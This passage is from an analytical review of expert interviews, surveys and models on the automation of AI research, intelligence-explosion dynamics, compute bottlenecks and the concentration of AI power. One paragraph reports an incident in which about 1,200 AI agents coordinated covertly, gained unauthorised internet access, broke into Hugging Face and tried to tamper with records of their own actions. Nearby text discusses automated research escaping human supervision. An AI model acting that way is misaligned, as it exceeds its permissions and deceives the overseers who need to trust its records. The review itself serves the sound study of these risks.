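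Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, participants said it would amplify other dangers, because faster progress would bring forward every harmful use of AI. In 17, they feared that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. Concentration of power came up in only six, although the paper's abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns.

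The interviewers defined the technology broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, which coding assistants already do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had used the same name for systems that could handle the whole development cycle on their own. Participants had discussed an intelligence explosion before comparing risks, so most probably had the stronger kind in mind, but the count of 20 may include answers about both kinds.

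Many participants expected outsiders to see little of this research. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 thought that companies or governments would increasingly reserve the strongest systems for internal use. The body of the paper lists only 20 clear answers: ten participants expected internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or other circumstances. Field and colleagues do not explain why the two counts differ.

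Participants who expected secrecy most often argued, in 12 interviews, that a released model would help competitors. In ten, participants pointed out that compute used to serve customers is not available for research. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Those who expected public release mostly argued that companies have to show investors growing revenue. If companies keep their best models to themselves, regulators will have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose.

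#### Companies and universities

Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Participants from the companies said they had watched earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be false. Academics worked in a culture where people reward criticism and remember decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that talk of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided".

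It is hard to tell from this who is right. Company staff see unreleased models, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies gain from impressing investors. A professor in China added that Chinese companies mostly want to build products and make money, and that people there consider an intelligence explosion far off.

The disagreement over obstacles is the closest the interviews come to comparing scaling with a new paradigm. The interviewers' list of follow-up questions included whether language models, several systems together or a new paradigm would automate research, but Field and colleagues don't report how many interviewees gave each answer.

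#### Red lines

Participants also disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one, such as "no autonomous self-improvement", is hard to enforce. Even a program that makes other programs run faster could count as self-improvement. One participant worried that setting a limit too early would block useful work and setting it too late would achieve nothing.

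Sceptics of red lines often preferred disclosure, such as compulsory reports on how much research AI does and on the models that companies use internally. Disclosure does not require agreement in advance on where the danger begins, but it only helps if somebody is ready to act on the reports.

#### What the numbers can bear

If the 25 participants had been a random sample, the 20 who put automated AI research near the top of their worries would be consistent with a true share of roughly 60% to 90%. But 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the share among all 182 could be anywhere from 11%, if every non-participant disagreed, to 97%, if every one agreed.

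The way answers were sorted also adds some uncertainty. Field identified the interview themes alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have found the same ones. To chart participants' positions, the team used Anthropic's Claude, which read one anonymised transcript at a time. Anthropic was among the companies whose researchers took part.

The interviews are much better evidence of how researchers reason. They show that some people who build the leading models take an intelligence explosion seriously and discuss it at work. Interviewees also gave concrete commercial reasons why it might begin out of public view.

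### How AI could enlarge its own workforce

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how automated research could accelerate AI. Its 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in the technology. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years.

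AI systems take over more and more research tasks, which has the same effect as hiring researchers. This larger workforce then produces better or cheaper AI, which enlarges the workforce again. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and an AI system uses about 5 × 10^5 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so those computers could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which puts the low end at two million, compared with the thousands of people who now do research at the leading companies. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

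More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Economists often describe this with the equation

g = cR^a A^(−b)

where A is the quality of the software, g its growth rate, R the research effort and c a constant. One way to measure A is by how little compute a given capability requires. The exponent a indicates how much extra effort helps, and b how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Their ratio, r = a/b, is called the returns to research effort.

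While humans do the research, R depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on the software itself. If A doubles because models need half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. R then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

g = c′A^(a−b)

with a new constant c′. If r is above 1, a is greater than b and every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r equals 1, progress continues at a steady rate. Below 1, it slows down, because discoveries get harder faster than the workforce grows.

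This is simplest when the software becomes cheaper to run. If the models become more capable instead, someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers equal one brilliant one. Chan and colleagues assume the effective workforce still grows in proportion to A, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

### Checking the tenfold figure

The estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues conclude that if r stayed at such levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

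Their supplement uses the averages a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so a − b is 0.39. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings. The first lasts 4.5 months, the current rate for training efficiency. The supplement rounds up to nine doublings and adds their lengths:

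4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

The arithmetic is right, and solving the equation exactly also gives 17 months. But in this model, an infinite number of doublings would take only 19 months, at which point the software would be infinitely good. The tenfold speed-up therefore comes two months before this impossible result. Chan and colleagues accept that the model breaks down eventually, and nobody knows whether it would still be accurate at 17 months.

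The value of a is also suspiciously high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6, as if they never duplicated one another's work. In the version of the model described by Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a is at most 1. Ho and Whitfill also consider values above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than its two parts. If a is set to 1 and r is left alone, the speed-up takes somewhat longer:

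| Returns to research effort (r) | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 14 months |
| 1.39, the ratio of the supplement's averages | 23 months |
| 1.2 | 37 months |
| 1 or less | never |

The timing is fairly robust as long as r is clearly above 1, but the evidence that it is above 1 is weak. Of the three 90% intervals, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1. The other two extend down to 0.73 and 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision work that inspired a technique language models rely on.

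They also tried a calculation based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget. It divides the yearly growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs, with compute given about two-thirds of the weight:

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

The growth rates are logarithmic, so 1.1 means roughly a tripling each year. This result is just below the threshold, but it leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly and would raise r if included. The data therefore allow for an explosion but do not show that one would happen.

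### What might stop the acceleration

Automated researchers would still need compute for experiments. In one version of their model, Ho and Whitfill assume that research effort depends one-third on labour and two-thirds on compute. Eight times as many researchers with the same chips would then only double the effort. The effective value of r would be a third of the original estimate, about 0.4 to 0.6, and the acceleration would fade.

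In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether labour can replace compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek adjusted their research staff and computing power as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. An elasticity above 1 means that extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute. Their basic model gave 2.58. A second model, which counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, gave −0.10.

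The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, while the largest AI models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive. If small experiments are enough to find good ideas, the first model is more relevant and an explosion looks possible. If researchers must test ideas at full size, extra labour adds almost nothing without more compute. The data are too limited to show which model is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and research compute is assumed to have always been one-third of training compute. Better algorithms would not necessarily remove the bottleneck, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also allow larger models, which require larger experiments.

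Even a real bottleneck may allow a very large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a standard economic formula in which labour and compute depend on each other. With a typical parameter value, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. This ceiling rules out endless acceleration, but governments would hardly notice the difference. Ord makes a similar point about a constant tenfold speed-up, which would produce a decade of progress every year.

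Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. AI research may work similarly, since a computer can test whether a change makes training cheaper. In biology, however, checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work.

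Some research tasks may be hard to automate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If both parts cost the same at first, making the improvable part free would only halve the total cost. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 15 of whom distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

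Training also takes time. By the ninth doubling in the 17-month calculation, software quality would double in about two weeks, whereas a large training run can now take three months or more. If every improvement required a new run of that length, each model would have to be about 64 times as efficient as the last to keep that pace. Companies can avoid some of the delay by improving a finished model. But Ord shows that if each round of improvement has a minimum length, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, no matter how large the improvements are. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate, settle at a fast but steady rate, and later level off.

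#### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the feedback was to sustaining itself in 2026. They measured capability with an index from Epoch AI and calculated that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported becoming four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, which is below the required 15%.

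The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. If the whole gain had come during the last eight points, the figure would be 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, that the evidence for any of the bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

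### How faster research could destabilise societies

Experts in the 2022 survey gave a fast takeoff the highest harm rating of any takeoff speed. Chan and colleagues warn that institutions might not keep up, and that some would fall behind more than others. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up attack and defence together. In biology, it might speed up the design of a virus and a vaccine equally, but the virus then spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

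People could also lose control of the research. As they did less of it, they would have fewer chances to notice faults and would understand less of what they saw. A system with harmful goals could pass them on to its successors. Chan and colleagues cite an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on hacking tests. The agents instead coordinated over an improvised message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. They were not doing AI research, but agents that developed new models would have at least as many opportunities to escape supervision.

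The same acceleration could weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. These checks depend on nobody being able to vastly outthink everybody else. A country could turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might act first to prevent this. Within a country, a group with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade important decision-makers. A leader who had automated much of the state would need help from fewer officials and soldiers to seize power.

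Chan and colleagues also give reasons why stability might survive. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it became superhuman in general. New technologies would still need physical experiments, supply chains and official approval. AI could speed up safety research and help institutions respond. Capabilities might also spread widely enough to prevent a monopoly, or they might help defenders more than attackers.

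These factors protect against some dangers better than others. Slow factories would delay new weapons, but they would not help people supervise automated research inside a data centre. If AI became superhuman only at hacking, society would have more time in other fields, but a small lead could still become decisive in cyberwarfare. Diffusion also offers less protection as progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that freely available models lag about four months behind the best closed ones. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate.

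Like many of the interviewed researchers, Chan and colleagues want companies to report more about automated research. They also propose that governments consider limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given time, whether the gains come from larger models or new methods. They warn that a government could abuse such a limit by slowing every company except one it favoured.

### Scaling as a stage on the way to a new paradigm

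Chan and colleagues include new paradigms among the advances that automated researchers could make. The two paths that the 2022 survey treated as alternatives could then happen in sequence. Companies would first scale up language models until the models could do most AI research. The models would then find a different way of learning, which the companies would run in the data centres they had built for scaling.

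Respondents who expected this sequence could reasonably have called it either a new paradigm, because language models would not themselves have become AGI, or scaling, because no human breakthrough was needed. Although the survey's harm ratings for the two categories were very different, some of those ratings might therefore have been for the same future.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system good only at improving benchmark scores could come across a method that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it, without setting out to find a new paradigm. Ord says such a change might matter because even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another approach could do with the same compute. If automated researchers brought today's methods close to the limit of neural networks, most of the remaining gains would have to come from a different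 approach.

Field and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who doubted that language models could produce ideas that create a new paradigm. Such ideas are rare and hard to recognise in advance, and machine-learning models tend to reproduce what is typical in their data. Automated research might even favour the existing paradigm. A new method often performs worse at first than one that thousands of people have refined, so a system rewarded for quick gains would discard it. The student nevertheless expected AI to find much more efficient ways of pretraining within a year or two, which would strengthen today's methods.

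However, language models could contribute to a breakthrough even if a human supplies the crucial idea. A researcher could propose fifty unusual designs and have AI agents build, test and improve all of them. The models would only need to be good at carrying out research, which the interviewed researchers mostly considered the easier part.

If scaled systems searched for a new paradigm, they could also find it much earlier than the 2022 respondents may have assumed. A search that would take people twenty years would take two at ten times the pace. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like method might need up to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. Two million automated researchers could supply that much labour within minutes if the work could be split up perfectly, but in practice the delay would depend on experiments and on steps that must be done in sequence.

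This weakens one of the best safety arguments for scaling, which is that developers could keep using their existing tests and safeguards. These might stop working when automated researchers switched to a new design, at a time when people understood the research less than before. Companies could first have the same AI systems study how to make the new design safe, but that would slow them down in a race. Governments that favoured scaling would therefore also need rules for what companies may do with the new methods their models find.

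## What larger expert surveys add

Several surveys since 2022 have together reached thousands of AI researchers and several hundred specialists in AI risk, foreign policy and national security, compared with 25 researchers in the interviews. Their questions covered single parts of the 2022 comparison, such as whether scaling will reach AGI or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. None of the surveys repeated the full comparison of how harmful scaling, a hybrid approach and a new paradigm would be.

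### Doubts that scaling will reach AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about scaling directly in a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The AAAI result is evidence only about likelihood. It fits the 2022 survey, whose respondents rated the current paradigm the least likely of the three, but it neither supports nor weakens their judgement that this paradigm would be the most harmful if it succeeded. Some researchers who doubt that scaling will reach AGI may still fear the attempt, because companies and states could race and release unsafe systems along the way. Others may conclude that there is little to fear for decades.

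The 76% also includes people who expect different futures. Some may think language models need only a few additions, such as the ability to keep learning, which would put them in the hybrid camp. Others may think deep learning is a dead end.

The AAAI survey question closest to the subject of danger was whether researchers should halt work on AGI until they can fully control it. About 70% of respondents opposed a halt. They may have thought the danger was small, AGI was far off, or nobody could enforce a halt, so their answers do not show how harmful they expected any path to be.

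### Who will be able to build the strongest systems

Foreign-policy specialists disagree about the concentration of AI in a few hands, one of the main political consequences that people attribute to scaling. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report on a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. CFR invited its members and those of an affiliated network of institutes, and received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Only 237 people answered every section, and 84% of respondents were based in North America.

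CFR asked how concentrated or diffused the ability to build frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the time) would be by 2035. Respondents moved a slider between "2-3 actors" and "dozens of actors". 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion. Only 10% chose a position near the middle, so most people had a definite opinion. But the percentages count everyone on either side of the midpoint, and someone who expected eight capable developers had to guess where to place the slider. With 362 responses, chance alone could move each figure by about five percentage points, so the survey does not show that more experts expect diffusion.

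Age made a much larger difference. Of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 53% of the 64 aged 50 to 64 and 32% of the 95 aged 65 or over. About 57% of the two younger groups combined expected concentration, the reverse of CFR's headline result. Brandt and Segal do not explain the divide. Older respondents may remember other technologies that spread after starting with a few governments and companies, or the age groups may differ in how closely they follow AI.

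CFR also asked how seven events would change these expectations if they happened within three years:

| Event | Effect on who can build frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A government nationalises a leading AI laboratory | over 60% expected more concentration |
| A serious AI accident | over 60% expected more concentration |
| A conflict between the United States and China | 53% expected more concentration |
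| A binding international treaty | 43% expected more concentration |
| Large protests against AI | 54% expected minimal effect |
| An open-source model matches the frontier | over 65% expected more diffusion |
| A coalition in the Global South builds shared computing facilities | over 65% expected more diffusion |

Respondents thought that a conflict would itself concentrate AI, perhaps because the United States and China would invest more and guard their advances more closely. This complicates the argument that concentrated AI leads to war. If respondents are right, concentration and conflict could appear together even if concentration had not caused the conflict.

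#### Whether the split is about scaling

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps probably hold incompatible views of how AI will develop. One expects larger models, more data and more compute to keep improving performance, so frontier AI would remain expensive and concentrated. The other expects breakthroughs in algorithms, chips or other technology to make frontier AI cheap enough for many developers. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal similarly argues that AI's effect on geopolitics will depend on its trajectory, including whether scaling keeps working.

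The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, contains no question about scaling, such as what frontier training would cost in 2035 or whether AGI would need a new method. None of the seven listed events was a technical breakthrough or a failure of scaling, although respondents could add others in an optional text box. In their fuller account of the results, Brandt and Segal are more cautious and mention a second possible explanation, that respondents understood "diffusion" in different ways.

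Brandt and Segal's claim about poorer countries has a similar problem. They report that 64% of experts think the Global South can benefit meaningfully only if developers move away from models that need enormous amounts of data, energy and compute. The questionnaire asked what would be most likely to open new paths of development there, and none of the listed answers mentioned a change in how AI works. The closest was that AI becomes "accessible at low cost", which a respondent could have chosen because prices for today's kind of model were falling.

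The explanation may still be correct for many respondents. But scaled models can also spread, and a new algorithm can stay secret, so someone's forecast of concentration or diffusion does not show what they believe about scaling. The survey is therefore evidence about how likely concentration is, but not about whether scaling would cause it.

### How bad the outcome could be

The largest set of answers about harm comes from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey.

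Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Across all respondents, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, while 38% put it at 10% or more.

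These answers concern harm if very capable AI arrives, whatever method produces it. They can't be divided between paths afterwards. Suppose a researcher sees a 25% chance that scaling will be the route and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome overall. She may believe that scaling carries a 20% risk and every other route none, since

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0% = 5%.

Or she may think scaling is perfectly safe and put the risk of the other routes at about 6.7%. The total is the same, so the survey would record the same answer in both cases.

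Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 73% for rulers who use AI to control their populations and 71% for worsening economic inequality. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether respondents chose a rating because a scenario seemed likely or because it would be disastrous. The list did not include a war or an arms race between states, so it covers political breakdown much better than international conflict.

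#### How typical the 2022 respondents were

Some answers from AI researchers offer a check on the 2022 survey, whose respondents came partly from forums on AI risk. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, and the median answer was 10%. Respondents to the 2022 survey gave a likelihood score of 0.45 to a far more extreme scenario, a takeoff within days at most.

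The two groups also seem to differ about AI that seeks power. The 2022 respondents gave influence-seeking AI a likelihood of 0.65. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043, and taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

The questions differ, and the 2022 scores are not true probabilities, but the gaps suggest that the people who rated scaling the most harmful path took sudden takeoff and power-seeking AI more seriously than AI researchers generally do. A larger and broader sample might have rated scaling less harmful, or it might have rated all three paths less harmful without changing their order.

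#### Why AI experts disagree about catastrophe

To find the beliefs behind these differences, Severin Field, who later led the interviews on automated AI research, surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to common arguments. The experts fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent that may escape control. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

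Only 21% of the surveyed experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bengio's warning that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to keep running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. That may mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who already worry look for them. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, however, 55% of AI researchers attributed other people's concerns about future risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

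Field's two groups would probably give different answers about scaling. People who see AI as a tool would regard a larger model mainly as a better tool, and have reason to worry most about who owns it. Those who see AI as an agent have reason to fear that a larger model will be harder to control. But each group could apply its reasoning to a new paradigm too, and Field did not ask them to compare that with scaling. His survey helps explain disagreement about harm in general.

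#### What national-security practitioners fear

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed people who might have to deal with an AI crisis while working in government. The survey, for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks and received 111 complete responses, all from people based in the United States. Most respondents (87%) worked or had worked for the US government.

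These practitioners gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 75%. They were much less pessimistic about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Only 26% put its probability at 10% or higher, and a majority put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1%. Many of them must therefore think that AI could operate outside human control without causing mass death, or they understood "outside human control" to include fairly minor incidents.

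IST's public statements make the results sound more alarming than they are. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, so at least half of them gave it no more than a one-in-three chance. But *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen.

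In the report's foreword, a retired general and IST's chief executive write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 34 people, which is 61% of the 56 who gave a concrete answer to both questions but 31% of the full sample. Only 25 of the 34 chose a higher range for the risk than for the acceptable limit, and the other nine chose the same range for both.

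The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the answers do not reflect that incident. The answers concern the likelihood of harm from AI in general. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked when respondents expected AGI-like systems, but not what technical approach would produce them. 80% of respondents said by 2035.

### Races and concentrated power

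A Delphi study of AI risks more directly addresses the features that are supposed to make scaling dangerous. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, although 79% were in Europe or North America. Each expert had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

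The organisers listed 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew well, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The levels ran from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A level-3 harm could mean 1 to 99 casualties, and a level-5 harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

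A risk's mean severity is the average of the levels, weighted by the percentages. Two experts can give the same mean but very different chances of catastrophe. An expert who assigns 0%, 10%, 45%, 30% and 15% to the five levels has a mean of 3.5, and so does one who assigns 10%, 15%, 25%, 15% and 35%, although the second thinks a catastrophe is more than twice as likely.

The experts did this twice. In the business-as-usual scenario, governments and organisations carry on as they do now and add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the results for the five most severe risks:

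| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

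The order within the top five means little, because the severity scores are nearly equal. "Catastrophe" also covers some outcomes that few people would call catastrophic. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's pay, the loss would reach $100 billion, even in a future that was good for most people.

#### Why these two risks ranked so high

Competitive dynamics means a race in which companies or states develop AI so fast that they are more likely to release unsafe systems. In their comments, experts treated it as a cause of other disasters. One traced severe harms to competitors who cut corners on safety, release systems too early, or let AI improve itself before anyone knows how to control it. Another compared AI companies to car and chemical manufacturers that had sold products they knew to be harmful, and expected AI companies to face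 stronger pressure because the winner might take the whole market.

This makes the rating hard to interpret. If a race led a company to release a model that helped somebody carry out a cyberattack, the same attack could count towards competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. The 68 experts who rated competitive dynamics had also all claimed expertise in it. When all 272 experts could choose up to three top concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. Power centralisation came second, with 23.5%.

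Power centralisation means AI concentrates wealth and power among those who own or control the strongest systems. Several experts described self-reinforcing advantages. The companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it, and large ones can use their control of computing power and distribution to squeeze out new competitors. One expert observed that the ten largest companies, by then mostly AI companies, had come to make up 38% of the S&P 500 share index.

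The experts expected pragmatic measures to cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, and from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall, but that cannot explain this difference, because power centralisation started higher. One expert thought that AI companies could slow the race between them fairly easily, for example by founding a joint insurance company that set safety standards for its members, but was less sure about races between states. Another expected measures against concentrated power to be weak because they focus on safety and because competition law works slowly.

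If scaling is dangerous mainly because it encourages a race, governments may be able to remove much of the danger without changing the technology. The usual safety measures will leave more of the danger in place if the main problem is that only a few can afford to scale. However, the experts had no detailed policy to assess and may have imagined very different measures.

#### What the Delphi experts wrote about scaling

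The two scenarios differ in how people respond to AI risks. Neither specifies how AI advances, so comparing them can't show whether scaling is more harmful than a new paradigm.

A few remarks connect scaling with danger. One expert wrote that "dangerous capabilities emerge as an emergent property of scaling AI systems" and are therefore hard to predict and control. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts gave economies of scale in computing as one reason some risks would persist despite mitigations. These remarks suggest that scaling carries risks, but they do not show that another path would carry fewer, since a new method could also produce unexpected abilities and make its owner rich.

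### Speed, rivalry and the kind of AI to build

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more people chose a faster pace than a slower one.

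This question was about the pace of research before human-level AI, not the length of the takeoff after it, so the answers don't necessarily contradict the 2022 survey, whose respondents rated a fast takeoff far more harmful than a slow one. Someone who accepts Altman's argument about the compute overhang might even want faster progress now to make the takeoff slower. Respondents also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed a major reason for disagreement. In practice, many people oppose slowing down because they expect a rival to continue.

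The national-security practitioners were just as divided. Asked to weigh the speed of development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed towards caution, but only about three more people leaned towards safety than towards speed.

They agreed more about AI's effect on great-power rivalry. A majority (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while only 7% expected it to reduce the risk and 27% were unsure. Most of the 12% who chose "other" wrote that the effect would depend on how states used AI, which country was ahead, and how the balance changed over time. Those are features of a trajectory, and the question did not specify any of them. The 54% is therefore evidence about AI's danger to international stability, averaged over whatever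 trajectories the respondents had in mind.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked which kind of AI developers should prioritise:

| | Narrow purpose | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 22% | 28% |
| High autonomy | 28% | 10% |

Of all the questions in these surveys, this one came closest to offering a choice between development paths. Leading companies are scaling up AI agents that are both general and autonomous, but only one in ten respondents wanted developers to prioritise that combination. Most respondents might therefore prefer something like Drexler's separate AI services or Bengio's non-agentic Scientist AI.

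However, they object to a kind of product, which developers could build in more than one way. Scaling up today's methods could produce a general system that only answers questions, and a brain-like algorithm could produce a highly autonomous agent. Respondents also chose what to prioritise, so their answers may reflect usefulness as well as danger. For example, a military planner might prefer a narrow system because it is easier to test before soldiers depend on it.

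### Why the groups are hard to compare

The groups seem to disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe, but they were estimating different events:

| Survey | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | An outcome as bad as human extinction, if machines surpass people at every task | The long run | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | A catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents chose 10% or more |
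| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | Five years from late 2025 | Mean 21.5% |

The highest figure is for the least extreme event, so it does not show that the Delphi experts were the most pessimistic group. They also rated only risks in their own fields, and people often choose a field because they think its subject is important.

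Rankings of threats are also hard to compare. In the IST survey, 72% of practitioners put deliberate misuse by adversaries among their top three threats to American security. Experts in the Delphi study chose up to three risks from a list of 24, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8%. That is more than twice the 12.5% each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random. IST's respondents had a shorter list and were considering the security of only one country.

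The groups are not entirely separate either. The IST report's first author, Tkeshelashvili, is also one of the Delphi study's 188 authors, many of whom served on its expert panel. Both teams found some respondents through recommendations from earlier ones. Agreement between the surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

The results come from different people answering different questions, so they can't simply be combined into a case against scaling. CFR's respondents disagreed about whether AI would be concentrated, Brandt and Segal connect concentration with scaling, the Delphi experts rated concentrated power as very harmful, and IST's practitioners expected AI to make a clash with China more likely.

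Even if the same people had answered both surveys, the totals would not show whether those who expected concentration also feared escalation. In the CFR survey 46% expected concentration, and in the IST survey 54% expected a greater risk of escalation. If the same 100 people had given both sets of answers, all 46 who expected concentration might be among the 54 who feared escalation, which would suggest that they saw a connection. But there could also be no overlap, in which case everybody who feared escalation would expect AI to spread widely.

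CFR did ask one question that could help. Its questionnaire described four futures and asked respondents to rank them from most stabilising to most destabilising. It defined stability by the likelihood of "great power conflict, crisis, and systemic disruption", which is close to the meaning of stability at issue here. The futures combined concentrated or diffused AI with coherent or fragmented international rules:

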